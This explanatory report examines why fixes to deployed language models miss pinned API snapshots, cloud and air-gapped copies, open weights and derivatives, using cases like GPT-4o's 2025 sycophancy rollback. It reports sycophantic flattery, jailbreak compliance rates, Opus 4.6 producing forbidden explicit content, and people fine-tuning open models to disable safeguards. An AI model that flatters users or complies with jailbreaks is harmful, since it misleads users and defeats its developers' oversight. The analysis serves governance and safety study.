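# Deployed model copies that corrections cannot reach: pinned API versions, open weights and derivatives

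## What does correcting a deployed model involve, and which copies must it reach?

A large language model produces text by running its input through billions of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. The weights determine how the model responds. If it refuses a harmless question about medicines, for instance, that is largely because of the values its weights took on in training. A developer deploys a model when it lets people outside the company use it. Every developer does this knowing that the model will sometimes behave in ways nobody intended, because the specification (the developer's written account of how the model should behave) leaves cases out and testing before release misses faults. Developers usually release the model anyway, watch for failures and revise.

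This policy works only if the revision reaches the systems in use. A popular model exists in many copies, and repairing the newest version does not by itself change the older copies or the models derived from them. An insurance company may have built its claims software on last year's version, a university may keep the weights on its own disks, and another firm may have trained a new model on the old one's answers.

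The reach of a correction is the share of a model's use that the correction changes. Suppose that of every 100 requests to a model, 50 go to the newest version, 30 go to an older version on the developer's machines, and 20 go to copies that people have downloaded. A correction made only in a new version has a reach of 50%. A filter that the developer puts in front of both hosted versions has a reach of 80%. No change the developer makes on its own machines affects the 20 requests that go to downloaded copies.

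### What a correction can change

A developer can change a model's weights or the systems around them, and an application's builder can change how the application uses the model. These changes take very different amounts of time.

Changing the weights means more training. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on new examples, such as a few thousand conversations in which the assistant politely disagrees with a mistaken user. The developer saves checkpoints, which are files that hold the weights at one point in training, for example just before and just after fine-tuning. Subtracting the earlier checkpoint from the later one gives a weight difference. If a weight was 0.50 before and 0.47 after, its entry in the difference is −0.03. A developer can add the whole difference to another model whose weights have the same layout.

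When the result is good enough, the developer releases it as a snapshot, a fixed version of a hosted model, such as Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, whose name ends with a date. A correction to the weights therefore normally creates a second model alongside the faulty one. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never updates the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and releases any updated version under a new name.

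OpenAI's *Changelog* gives some idea of how often a deployed model is updated. OpenAI uses the name chat-latest for the model currently in ChatGPT, and it put new snapshots behind that name on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, at intervals of six to nine weeks. Those updates included general improvements as well as repairs, so the intervals are little evidence of how fast OpenAI could release an urgent fix. Reverting to an earlier version is easier because the old weights already exist, and OpenAI did this with GPT-4o after a faulty update in April 2025.

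The serving layer is everything that surrounds the weights when a company hosts a model. It includes:

- the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text ("answer in the customer's language");
- safety classifiers, smaller models that flag or block certain requests and answers, such as instructions for making a nerve agent;
- request routing, which decides which model or machine handles a request, for example by sending easy questions to a cheaper model;
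- sampling, the procedure that picks each next word from the probabilities the model computes, for example by always taking the likeliest.

A provider can change any of this without training anything. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding pictures. The model names stayed the same, and customers received the fix without doing anything. OpenAI did not specify where the bug was, but the speed is typical of a repair outside the weights. The serving layer can also include safeguards against the model's own conduct. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor that checks the model's work as an agent for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review.

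The serving layer sits in front of every snapshot, so a change there can reach customers who have stayed on an old version. Anthropic warns its customers that updates to routing, classifiers or sampling occasionally produce small differences in behaviour even though the weights have not changed. This kind of correction leaves the fault in the weights, so anyone who runs them without the classifier gets the old behaviour back. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can trivially disable filters shipped alongside downloadable weights.

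The application is the customer's own software: its prompts, the tools it lets the model use, its checks on the answers and the model name it calls. In an afternoon, a customer can remove a model's permission to issue refunds. Changing the model name is also a small edit, though OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests against both models and compare the outputs before switching. The model's developer can recommend these changes but cannot make them.

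### Who controls each copy

In the table below, the developer is the company that trained the original model, and the provider is whoever runs a copy and answers requests to it. Often they are the same company. The rows are ordered roughly by how much control the developer has, from most to least.

| Kind of copy | Who holds the weights | Who can change its behaviour | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
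| Alias: a model name that the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot | Provider | Provider, by redirecting the name or through the serving layer | Provider |
| Pinned snapshot: one named version that an application always calls | Provider | Provider, through the serving layer; customer, by calling another version | Provider |
| Copy on a partner's cloud | Cloud company | Developer supplies a new version, cloud company offers it, customer's settings often decide when it takes over | Cloud company |
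| Fine-tune hosted by the provider | Provider | Customer, by training again if the provider allows it; provider, through the serving layer | Provider |
| Copy in a customer's isolated network | Customer or its contractor, sometimes in protected form | Customer, by installing a replacement | Customer |
| Downloaded weights | Everyone who has downloaded them | Each holder, for that holder's copy | Each holder, for that holder's copy |
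| Derivative: a model made from another model's weights | Its maker, and anyone the maker shares it with | Each holder | Each holder |
| Distilled student: a model trained on another model's outputs | Whoever trained it, and anyone they share it with | Each holder | Each holder |

When an application calls a model by an alias, the model's developer can change the weights behind it overnight. On Anthropic's service, the alias claude-sonnet-4-5 leads to the most recent dated snapshot of that model. Customers cannot always recognise an alias by sight. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but refers to a fixed snapshot, and this confusion is common enough that Anthropic's documentation addresses it. A name that looks fixed can also lead to an updated model, as when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, both in ChatGPT and for outside developers, without changing its name.

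Pinning means setting an application to call one named snapshot instead of whichever version is newest. For example, a bank has pinned gpt-5-2025-08-07 if it has tested its software against that snapshot and calls it by that exact name. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the hosts of closed models, whose weights are not public, can roll out fixes universally. Hosts do have that power, but a company that promises never to alter the weights behind a name has given up part of it. The company can still change the serving layer or shut the snapshot off. Providers shut a snapshot off at retirement, the date after which they no longer answer requests to it. The bank's snapshot retires on 11 December 2026, though OpenAI may in some cases sell dedicated capacity to customers who want a model after its shutdown.

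Many customers use a developer's model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, so any correction involves the developer, the cloud company and the customer. The cloud company sets the retirement dates on the platforms it operates, and these can differ from the developer's own, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)*. Bedrock is Amazon's service for running other companies' models, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* governs models launched on it since September 2026. Under those terms, Amazon does not move customers to a newer model automatically. Requests to the old model start to fail at its end date, unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's provider. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms even on Bedrock, including the exception that lets OpenAI shorten the notice period for safety reasons.

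Microsoft lets customers choose how a standard deployment is upgraded. They can have it move to a new default version when one appears, have it move only when its current version expires, or opt out of upgrades, in which case it stops working when its version is retired. Two companies using the same OpenAI model through Microsoft may therefore receive the same correction months apart. In its cloud for US government agencies, Microsoft does not upgrade a model automatically if the new version is unavailable in the same region and deployment type. On Amazon's cloud, either Amazon or the model's developer may run the copy. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* lists a service that Anthropic operates itself on Amazon's cloud as an alternative to the one Amazon operates.

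A hosted fine-tune is a model that a customer has trained further on the developer's hardware, say to write in the style of a law firm. The developer controls that hardware completely and can switch the model off. OpenAI, for example, shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same date as their base model. Replacing a fine-tune's behaviour is harder than replacing an ordinary copy's, because a corrected base model lacks the customer's training and somebody has to run that training again. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's self-serve platform, though their existing fine-tunes will keep running until the base models shut down. After that date, a fault in the weights of one of these fine-tunes will remain for as long as the model runs.

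Some customers, especially defence and intelligence agencies, run a model inside a network that the developer cannot enter. The clearest public description is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of War over being designated a risk to the military supply chain. The court found, on evidence that the government did not rebut, that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it has delivered it to the department's systems. Anthropic also cannot see the department's prompts, so it may not learn of a failure unless the customer reports one. The government version comes with a monitor, but it cannot intervene and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. To correct such a copy, Anthropic must train a new model to replace the old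 one completely, and the cloud provider and the department test the replacement before anyone uses it in operations. This testing helps protect the customer from harmful changes but also delays useful ones.

The same order describes a contrasting case from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Because the agency was using that copy, Anthropic could work with its partners and the government to fix the problem promptly.

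A second court has since ruled for the government on a parallel designation. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that a 2–1 majority of the federal appeals court in Washington thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. The two rulings are easier to reconcile technically than legally, because a developer controls the design of the next model it supplies whether or not it can access the one already installed.

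A customer who has the machine running a model may still not have usable weights. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* covers generative models for fully air-gapped sites, which have no outside connection, and Gemini models on hardware in the customer's building that stays connected to Google. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* presents confidential computing as a way to protect the weights while the model runs. The processor keeps its working memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. The developer may therefore keep some control over such a copy even though it is on the customer's premises.

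Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4. The developer can publish a better version, but each holder decides whether to install it. The same would be true of stolen weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

Holders also make new models, or derivatives, from the ones they have. They may fine-tune a model, merge models (by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned versions of one model, for example) or quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits, such as 0.47 for 0.4731, so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Casper and colleagues describe open-weight models that pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across national borders, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm. Some modifications are meant to undo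 corrections. For example, they report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A start-up might collect a million answers from a large model and train a small one to imitate them. The student has its own weights and may not share the teacher's internal layout, so a repair to the teacher's weights may not fit it. Developers can also distill their own models. OpenAI sells a distilled voice model, GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, and can correct or retire it like any other snapshot it hosts. The last row of the table refers to a student trained by someone other than the teacher's developer.

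### Three meanings of "reversible"

People who call a deployment reversible, or irreversible, may have any of three things in mind.

Stopping further distribution means no one new gets the model. Amazon does this on Bedrock during a model's last months, when existing customers can keep using it but new customers cannot adopt it. A site can do something similar for open weights by deleting the download page, but people who already have the file can still pass it on.

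Replacing the behaviour of existing copies means changing how systems already running the model act. Redirecting an alias does this for every application that calls it. Switching a copy off is the crudest form of replacement, since an application that gets an error message no longer gets the faulty answer. Whether a developer can replace behaviour in these ways depends almost entirely on the kind of copy. It may be possible for copies in the first row of the table but not for those in the sixth.

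Undoing harm already done is a separate task, because the harm lies outside the model. In the mild case of the image-encoding bug, OpenAI's fix of 25 September changed how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled pictures from then on, and OpenAI recommended that customers retry the affected work. A firm whose software had misread an invoice during those three days still had to find the invoice and get its money back. That requires a record of what the faulty copy did. A provider may have one for the models it hosts, but downloaded weights generally have no central record because, as Casper and colleagues note, nobody can monitor their use centrally.

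## What happens to a pinned API version when the provider fixes a fault?

Companies that build software on a hosted model reach it through an API (application programming interface). Each request includes a model name, and the provider runs the weights assigned to that name. When the provider fixes a fault by training new weights, a customer gets the fix only if the provider assigns those weights to the name or the customer switches to a different name. A pinned name always refers to the same weights, so the customer keeps using the faulty ones until they change the name or the provider retires that version.

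### How names lead to weights

Starting with the 4.6 generation, each of Anthropic's undated model names refers to a fixed snapshot, so a software team that uses claude-opus-4-6 in its code has pinned a version, even if it didn't intend to. If Anthropic trains a fault out of the model, it releases the corrected weights under another name, such as claude-opus-4-7, and the team's application keeps using the old weights.

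OpenAI has offered both dated snapshots and undated names, which it occasionally redirects to a different snapshot. On 15 December 2025 it released a new snapshot of its small voice model, and four weeks later, on 13 January 2026, it moved the name gpt-realtime-mini to that snapshot. Anyone using the undated name then got the new weights without doing anything. Customers who wanted the old behaviour back could call gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06.

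A few OpenAI API model names, including chat-latest, point to whichever model ChatGPT is using. Although OpenAI's *Chat Latest* recommends a different model for production software, these names can deliver a behavioural fix quickly. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to make its tone more measured and redirected gpt-5.2-chat-latest to the model then in ChatGPT.

| Name in the request | Where it leads | When a fix to the weights arrives |
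|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-4-6 | One fixed snapshot | Never under this name |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | One fixed snapshot | Never under this name |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | The most recent dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 | If Anthropic releases another dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 |
| gpt-realtime-mini | A snapshot that OpenAI chooses | When OpenAI redirects the name |
| chat-latest | The latest model in ChatGPT | When OpenAI updates the name to follow ChatGPT |

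An undated model name does not always point to the newest snapshot. OpenAI released gpt-4o-2024-11-20 in November 2024. According to a post apparently from late March 2025 in the OpenAI forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, the undated name gpt-4o still pointed to the August 2024 snapshot. A customer who had chosen the undated name to stay current would have been a version behind for four months.

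Customers who do change the name usually get much more than the fix. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT by testing many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combining them into one new model. A bank that wants a model to stop inventing account numbers must also accept whatever else changed, perhaps a chattier style or a different table layout. Ordinary software companies often issue patches that change only a few lines of code, but neither company's naming rules provide for an equivalent.

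### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o, the best-documented repair of a deployed model's behaviour, shows what these rules mean in practice. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

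The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with several other changes that had each looked helpful, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

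OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Scores on its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy.

By Sunday, 27 April, the company had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It made two repairs, and they work at different levels.

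Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt but left the sycophantic weights in place. The change took effect quickly, and OpenAI says it removed much of the harm, though it gives no measurements. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin's argument that prompting alone cannot easily reverse sycophancy once fine-tuning has put it into a model's weights.

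On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable while it moved an enormous amount of traffic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Free users had the old version by Tuesday morning, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying users would have it later that day. The faulty weights had been in full use for about four days.

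This rollback was unusually easy because the fault was only days old and all ChatGPT users were using a copy that OpenAI could replace. If the fault had been in GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024, OpenAI would have had no good version to return to and would have had to train one.

### Which API names carried the faulty update?

None of the dated GPT-4o snapshots contained the faulty update. The newest, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, was five months older than the update, and Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found that this snapshot was still the newest in August 2026. The plain name gpt-4o pointed to one of the dated snapshots, so it was also unaffected.

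The doubtful case is chatgpt-4o-latest, an API name meant to follow whatever version of GPT-4o was in ChatGPT. OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *ChatGPT-4o*, lists no dated version that a customer could pin. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March 2025, it made the new version available under this name immediately, according to its announcement, reproduced in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025). If OpenAI did the same in April, customers using the name would have received the sycophantic model.

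Reports from that weekend conflict on whether the update reached the API. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), published on the day the rollout finished, says the new version was available only in ChatGPT and not yet to developers. The Decoder wrote a day later that chatgpt-4o-latest still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model, but it may have been describing the name in general without checking. OpenAI's own accounts mention only ChatGPT. Its API changelog doesn't list the April update, but it also omits the March update, which did reach the API.

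Neowin's report is the more specific of the two, so the update was probably not in the API on 25 April. It is unclear whether OpenAI redirected chatgpt-4o-latest to it before Monday's rollback. At most, one GPT-4o name in the API pointed to the faulty version for a few days.

An application pinned to gpt-4o-2024-11-20 therefore did not receive the sycophantic update or need the rollback. The pin protected it because the fault arrived after the snapshot. But pinning also preserves any fault already in the snapshot. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, and after the rollback it planned to change its training to steer models away from sycophancy. That training could not change the November snapshot, so if an application built on it was too agreeable in 2024, it was just as agreeable a year later.

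A customer on a moving name gets each new fault as it appears but usually loses it when the provider reacts, which took days in this case, while a customer on a fixed name avoids new faults but keeps every old one until somebody decides to switch. Which policy is safer depends on how often updates make a model worse and how quickly the provider notices. One incident cannot settle that, but April 2025 shows that a careful company can release a worse model even after good test results.

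Some customers might have wanted to pin the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which ChatGPT users went back to after the rollback. OpenAI said that March that it planned to bring this version's improvements to a dated model in the coming weeks, but Wu found that it never did. Until OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026, anyone who wanted the later GPT-4o through the API had to use that name, which OpenAI could redirect to a different version at any time.

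### What the provider can still change

The provider can still change the serving layer around a pinned snapshot, for example to repair bugs. On 13 March 2026, six months before its image fix for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI fixed a small bug in GPT-5.4 by updating its image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. It told customers that they did not need to act. The fix may have reached pinned versions, but the changelog entry lists the undated name gpt-5.4 and does not specify whether the repair covered dated snapshots. An image encoder is also normally a neural network with its own weights, so replacing one is closer to changing the model than adding a filter would be.

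Classifiers can change a model's behaviour much more visibly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it put classifiers in front of the model to flag questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the system refused some flagged prompts and gave others to a weaker model. In Anthropic's own applications, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts in Fable 5's place. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

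Anthropic could put a similar classifier in front of an older snapshot without changing its weights. This would work well only for faults that involve a category of text the classifier can recognise and for which a refusal is an acceptable result.

Sycophancy fails on both counts. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job to sell hand-painted umbrellas, and it calls the plan brilliant. Praise is not forbidden content, and the same sentence might be right in reply to a different plan. Withholding the answer would not help either, because the person needs a more candid answer, which only the model's weights can produce.

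Changing how the system samples answers does little more to correct the fault. If the weights give a 90% probability to an answer that opens with praise and 10% to one that opens with a doubt, a system that always picks the likeliest opening will praise every time, while one that picks in proportion to the probabilities will express doubt one time in ten. The provider could generate several answers and have a second model choose the most candid, but it would pay several times as much for each reply, and the method fails whenever all the candidates are flattering. Sampling has the same limits with weak arithmetic or overconfident medical advice, where the provider needs better answers than the model tends to produce.

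In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on a Sunday night to ask for candour, and this evidently helped. The change could reach everyone using ChatGPT, but applications built on the API normally supply their own system prompts, so a company selling a coaching app would have had to add such an instruction itself. A provider could add hidden instructions to API customers' requests, but these would compete with prompts the customers had carefully tested. Anthropic would also find this hard to reconcile with its promise to leave a model's configuration unchanged.

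Unlike other serving-layer repairs, routing can improve almost any behaviour, because it has different weights answer the request. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations in ChatGPT to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, regardless of which model the user had selected. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o and mentioned a painful divorce could get replies from a different model partway through the conversation. OpenAI regarded GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, so routing was a correction for those conversations, but it also replaced the model the user had chosen. Wu, who analysed 61,846 posts on X from a campaign to keep GPT-4o, describes changes like this one as part of what the campaigners were contesting. If a business has pinned a snapshot through an API, routing its requests to another model would defeat the purpose of the pin.

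### Can customers tell that something has changed?

Providers do not always announce changes in the serving layer. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic secretly limited how useful Claude Fable 5 was for AI research, then withdrew the policy in June 2026 after researchers and developers accused it of sabotage. Customers could not tell from the model's name that these limits existed. A provider could make a safety correction just as quietly, and customers would have just as much trouble telling whether the change was deliberate or accidental.

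When a model's behaviour changes under the same version name, Anthropic advises customers to suspect its infrastructure first, but outsiders have little means of checking. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) gives an example from an experiment on AI agents that adapt to an evaluator's preferences, in which the evaluator was a pinned GPT-4o snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The strength of the measured effect averaged 1.18 in eight runs in May 2026. In eight runs in June, with the same procedure and model name, it was exactly zero every time.

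The authors conclude that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. The difference is far too large to be chance, but there are other possible explanations. A change to a classifier or to sampling could also alter an evaluator's answers without changing the weights. The exact zeros in all eight runs could also come from a script that had stopped reading the answers correctly, for instance after a small change in their format. This single case is weak evidence that OpenAI changes the weights behind dated names, but it is better evidence that customers who pin a version should still rerun their tests from time to time.

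### Claude Opus 4.6, an old version still on sale

In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 became a test of how much a provider does about a known fault in a fixed snapshot. Anthropic had released the model in February and had since released several newer ones. *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, a news brief by Scott that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, reports that Opus 4.6 produced sexually explicit content in response to 10 out of 10 direct requests, with no special tricks, although Anthropic's usage rules forbid it. A researcher who reported the weakness through Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, received only automated replies.

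Ten requests is a small sample, but if they were typical, ten successes out of ten suggest a true compliance rate of at least about 70%. Scott's account is second-hand and omits the wording of the requests and any system prompt, either of which could have affected the result.

It is also unclear whether newer Claude models behave better. Scott implies that they do but gives no test results for them. In Anthropic's own evaluations of Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026, the model usually responded harmlessly to single harmful requests and performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of the company's usage policy. Those results combine many kinds of misuse, and they compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, not Opus 4.6.

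If the newer models do refuse, customers of Opus 4.6 would still get the improvement only by switching to another model name. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Ramp, a business credit card company, showing that Opus 4.6 accounted for 6.9% of its customers' spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026, more than Sonnet 5 or the newly released Opus 5. A correction that existed only in the newer models' weights would have missed at least that share of the spending. Dubach (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, noted in November that Anthropic still offered the snapshot as a legacy model and would not retire it before 5 February 2027.

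The serving layer can still block explicit text, because classifiers can recognise it fairly reliably and the policy calls for refusal. Anthropic was already screening prompts to Fable 5 on other subjects, so it had the tools to do this. If Opus 4.6 was still complying with every request in August, its unchanged weights cannot fully explain why.

A company might hold back from adding a filter because it adds cost to every request and would sometimes block a novelist, a sexual-health clinic or a lawyer working on an assault case. Customers who pinned the model to keep its behaviour stable would see refusals that had never appeared in their tests. Anthropic may also have thought it less urgent to block explicit writing for adults than to block help with weapons or hacking, which would be defensible.

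Even a filter might not have covered every hosted copy. Scott notes that customers could also get Opus 4.6 through Microsoft's Azure Foundry and Amazon Bedrock. Where a cloud company operates the service, it would have to install the filter too, or its customers would still receive outputs that the filter blocks for Anthropic's own customers.

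## Why do applications stay on old versions, and when do those versions shut down?

Customers still using Claude Opus 4.6 in August 2026 could have switched to a newer Claude by editing a model name. Software teams often hesitate to switch because they have tuned and tested their product on one set of weights, and nobody can give them a full list of what the next set does differently. Others haven't yet made the change. The old weights stay in service until whoever hosts them shuts them off.

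### Prompts that fit one version

The prompt behind a commercial product can run to several pages. Its writer adds a sentence whenever the model does something wrong ("do not put quotation marks around column names") and stops when the tests pass, so the finished prompt is fitted to the behavior of one model.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks that look fine in a chat window but stop the code from running. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems, and the March version still solved 52%. A product that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have broken after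 the upgrade, even though the June version was better at programming.

In the same study, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The June version called nearly all of the 1,000 test numbers composite, which scores about 50% because half of them were prime. It had also mostly stopped writing out the steps that the prompt asked for, so the drop is better evidence of worse instruction-following than of worse arithmetic.

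Teams that stayed on the March version of GPT-4 to keep their code running also kept a model that was easier to misuse. Chen and colleagues put 100 sensitive questions inside a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. The March version answered 78% of them directly, compared with 31% for the June version.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, ran four toxic-comment detection prompts on five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. They treated every pair of models as a possible upgrade, and accuracy fell in 58.8% of cases. On one set of comments, a detailed description of toxicity was the best prompt for four of the models, but on the newest it scored 8.7 percentage points lower than a short instruction with two examples.

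A developer can try to make upgrades less disruptive. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a project at Apple, studied negative flips, which are cases that the old version of a model gets right and the new one gets wrong. The researchers took an updated model that they had already fine-tuned for a task and trained it further. This training pulled the model towards the old version's predictions wherever it chose the wrong next word, and otherwise towards the predictions it had made before the extra training. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an upgrade from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

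This method could make customers more willing to upgrade, but it partly conflicts with the purpose of a correction, which is to stop the model from repeating an old mistake. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that if a new model is going to be wrong anyway, it should be wrong in the same way as the old one, because users have learned to work around the old mistakes.

Upgrades still cause regressions in much stronger models. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and chance could not explain the difference. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on a test of following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but results became reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points,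 though nearly all of that drop disappeared when scoring ignored small differences in format. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were inconsistent, so a product that does easier work would probably see fewer changes.

Two companies have published accounts of their own upgrades. Tursio sells software that turns plain-English questions into database searches, and it had to stop using GPT-4-32k and then GPT-4.5-preview when OpenAI scheduled them for shutdown. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's old prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. With rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. Even with only 2% of tests failing, the team had to work out which searches had stopped working and why.

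Verint, which makes software for call centres, had less trouble with its prompt. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. In tests on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the prompt written for Haiku did about as well as prompts adapted to the new model. Verint chose Nova 2 Lite for work involving files and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B for most of the rest. After the switch, Anthropic's corrections to Claude could no longer affect the product.

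### Approval and research

Some companies stay on a version because an auditor or a compliance department has approved it. A bank that has shown its auditors how one snapshot treats loan applicants still lacks that evidence for the next snapshot. Public data on how much this delays upgrades is scarce, but Casey and colleagues provide some of the closest available in their account of Verint, a software company. Before Verint tests a model's answers, it vets the model for bias, privacy and compliance risks, licence terms, cost and availability in the right countries, and this vetting eliminated many candidates. Verint was following its own internal rules, and a hospital or an insurer that answers to a regulator may need longer.

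Researchers need the model they are studying to stay the same. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 questions from opinion polls, 27% of its answers changed between the March and June 2023 versions. Two runs of the March version differed on only 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version on 7%, so most of the change came from the update.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent case. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, both times through the same API name, which OpenAI could point to updated versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In the OpenAI forum thread *Feature Request*, a user asked for dated versions of gpt-5-chat-latest so that researchers could compare results over time. Another user replied that the model worked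 best for their product, but relying on it without a fixed version was too risky.

### Most projects switch after the shutdown

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that replaced a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and compared their dates with the official shutdown dates. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown, and the median replacement was 39 days late. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones, and Kim found no sign that projects prepared earlier for their second model retirement than for their first.

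Applications seem to stay on old versions more often through neglect than through deliberate pinning. Kim's reviewers found a dated snapshot named as the immediate cause in only 6 of 118 replacements. In 94% of cases, developers had written the model's name directly into the program's source code, and most did not change it until after the model was no longer available.

The 82% figure overstates how many working products broke. Kim's reviewers classed 40% of the late replacements as repairs to software in use. Most of the others were planned changes that mentioned no breakage, or cleanups of old model lists. The sample is public code, which includes many hobby projects, and companies with paying customers probably read retirement notices more carefully. However, Kim could not count projects that never replaced the model.

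Developers seem to prepare earlier when they get more notice, though not always. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, and 89% of replacements came after the shutdown. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and 13% came after the shutdown. But customers had to rewrite software to leave that API, which gave them another good reason to start early. OpenAI gave six months' notice for gpt-4-vision-preview, and 97% of replacements still came after the shutdown.

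Once an old model is shut down, an application that still depends on it fails and stops giving the model's faulty answers, even if its developers have been slow to switch. The failure sometimes creates a new fault, though. Kim found programs whose error handling hid the missing model, including one for identifying breeds that always answered "Golden Retriever".

### How providers retire a version

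Only retiring a version moves every customer pinned to it. Some customers will not switch even if the provider recommends a better model or makes it cheaper. Once requests to the old name fail, they have to choose another model. Most choose a newer one from the same company, and only 8% of the projects in Kim's study changed provider.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as its Codex programming models. For previews, the notice can be as short as two weeks. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for any publicly released model, and the company often gives little more than that. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it shut the model down on 30 November, which also ended the alias claude-sonnet-4-5. Claude Opus 4.5 is getting exactly 60 days' notice,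 from 23 November to 22 January 2027.

Anthropic also publishes a date before which it doesn't expect to retire each model, usually a year after release. Reaching that date doesn't trigger a shutdown. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date on 15 October 2026 and is still fully supported.

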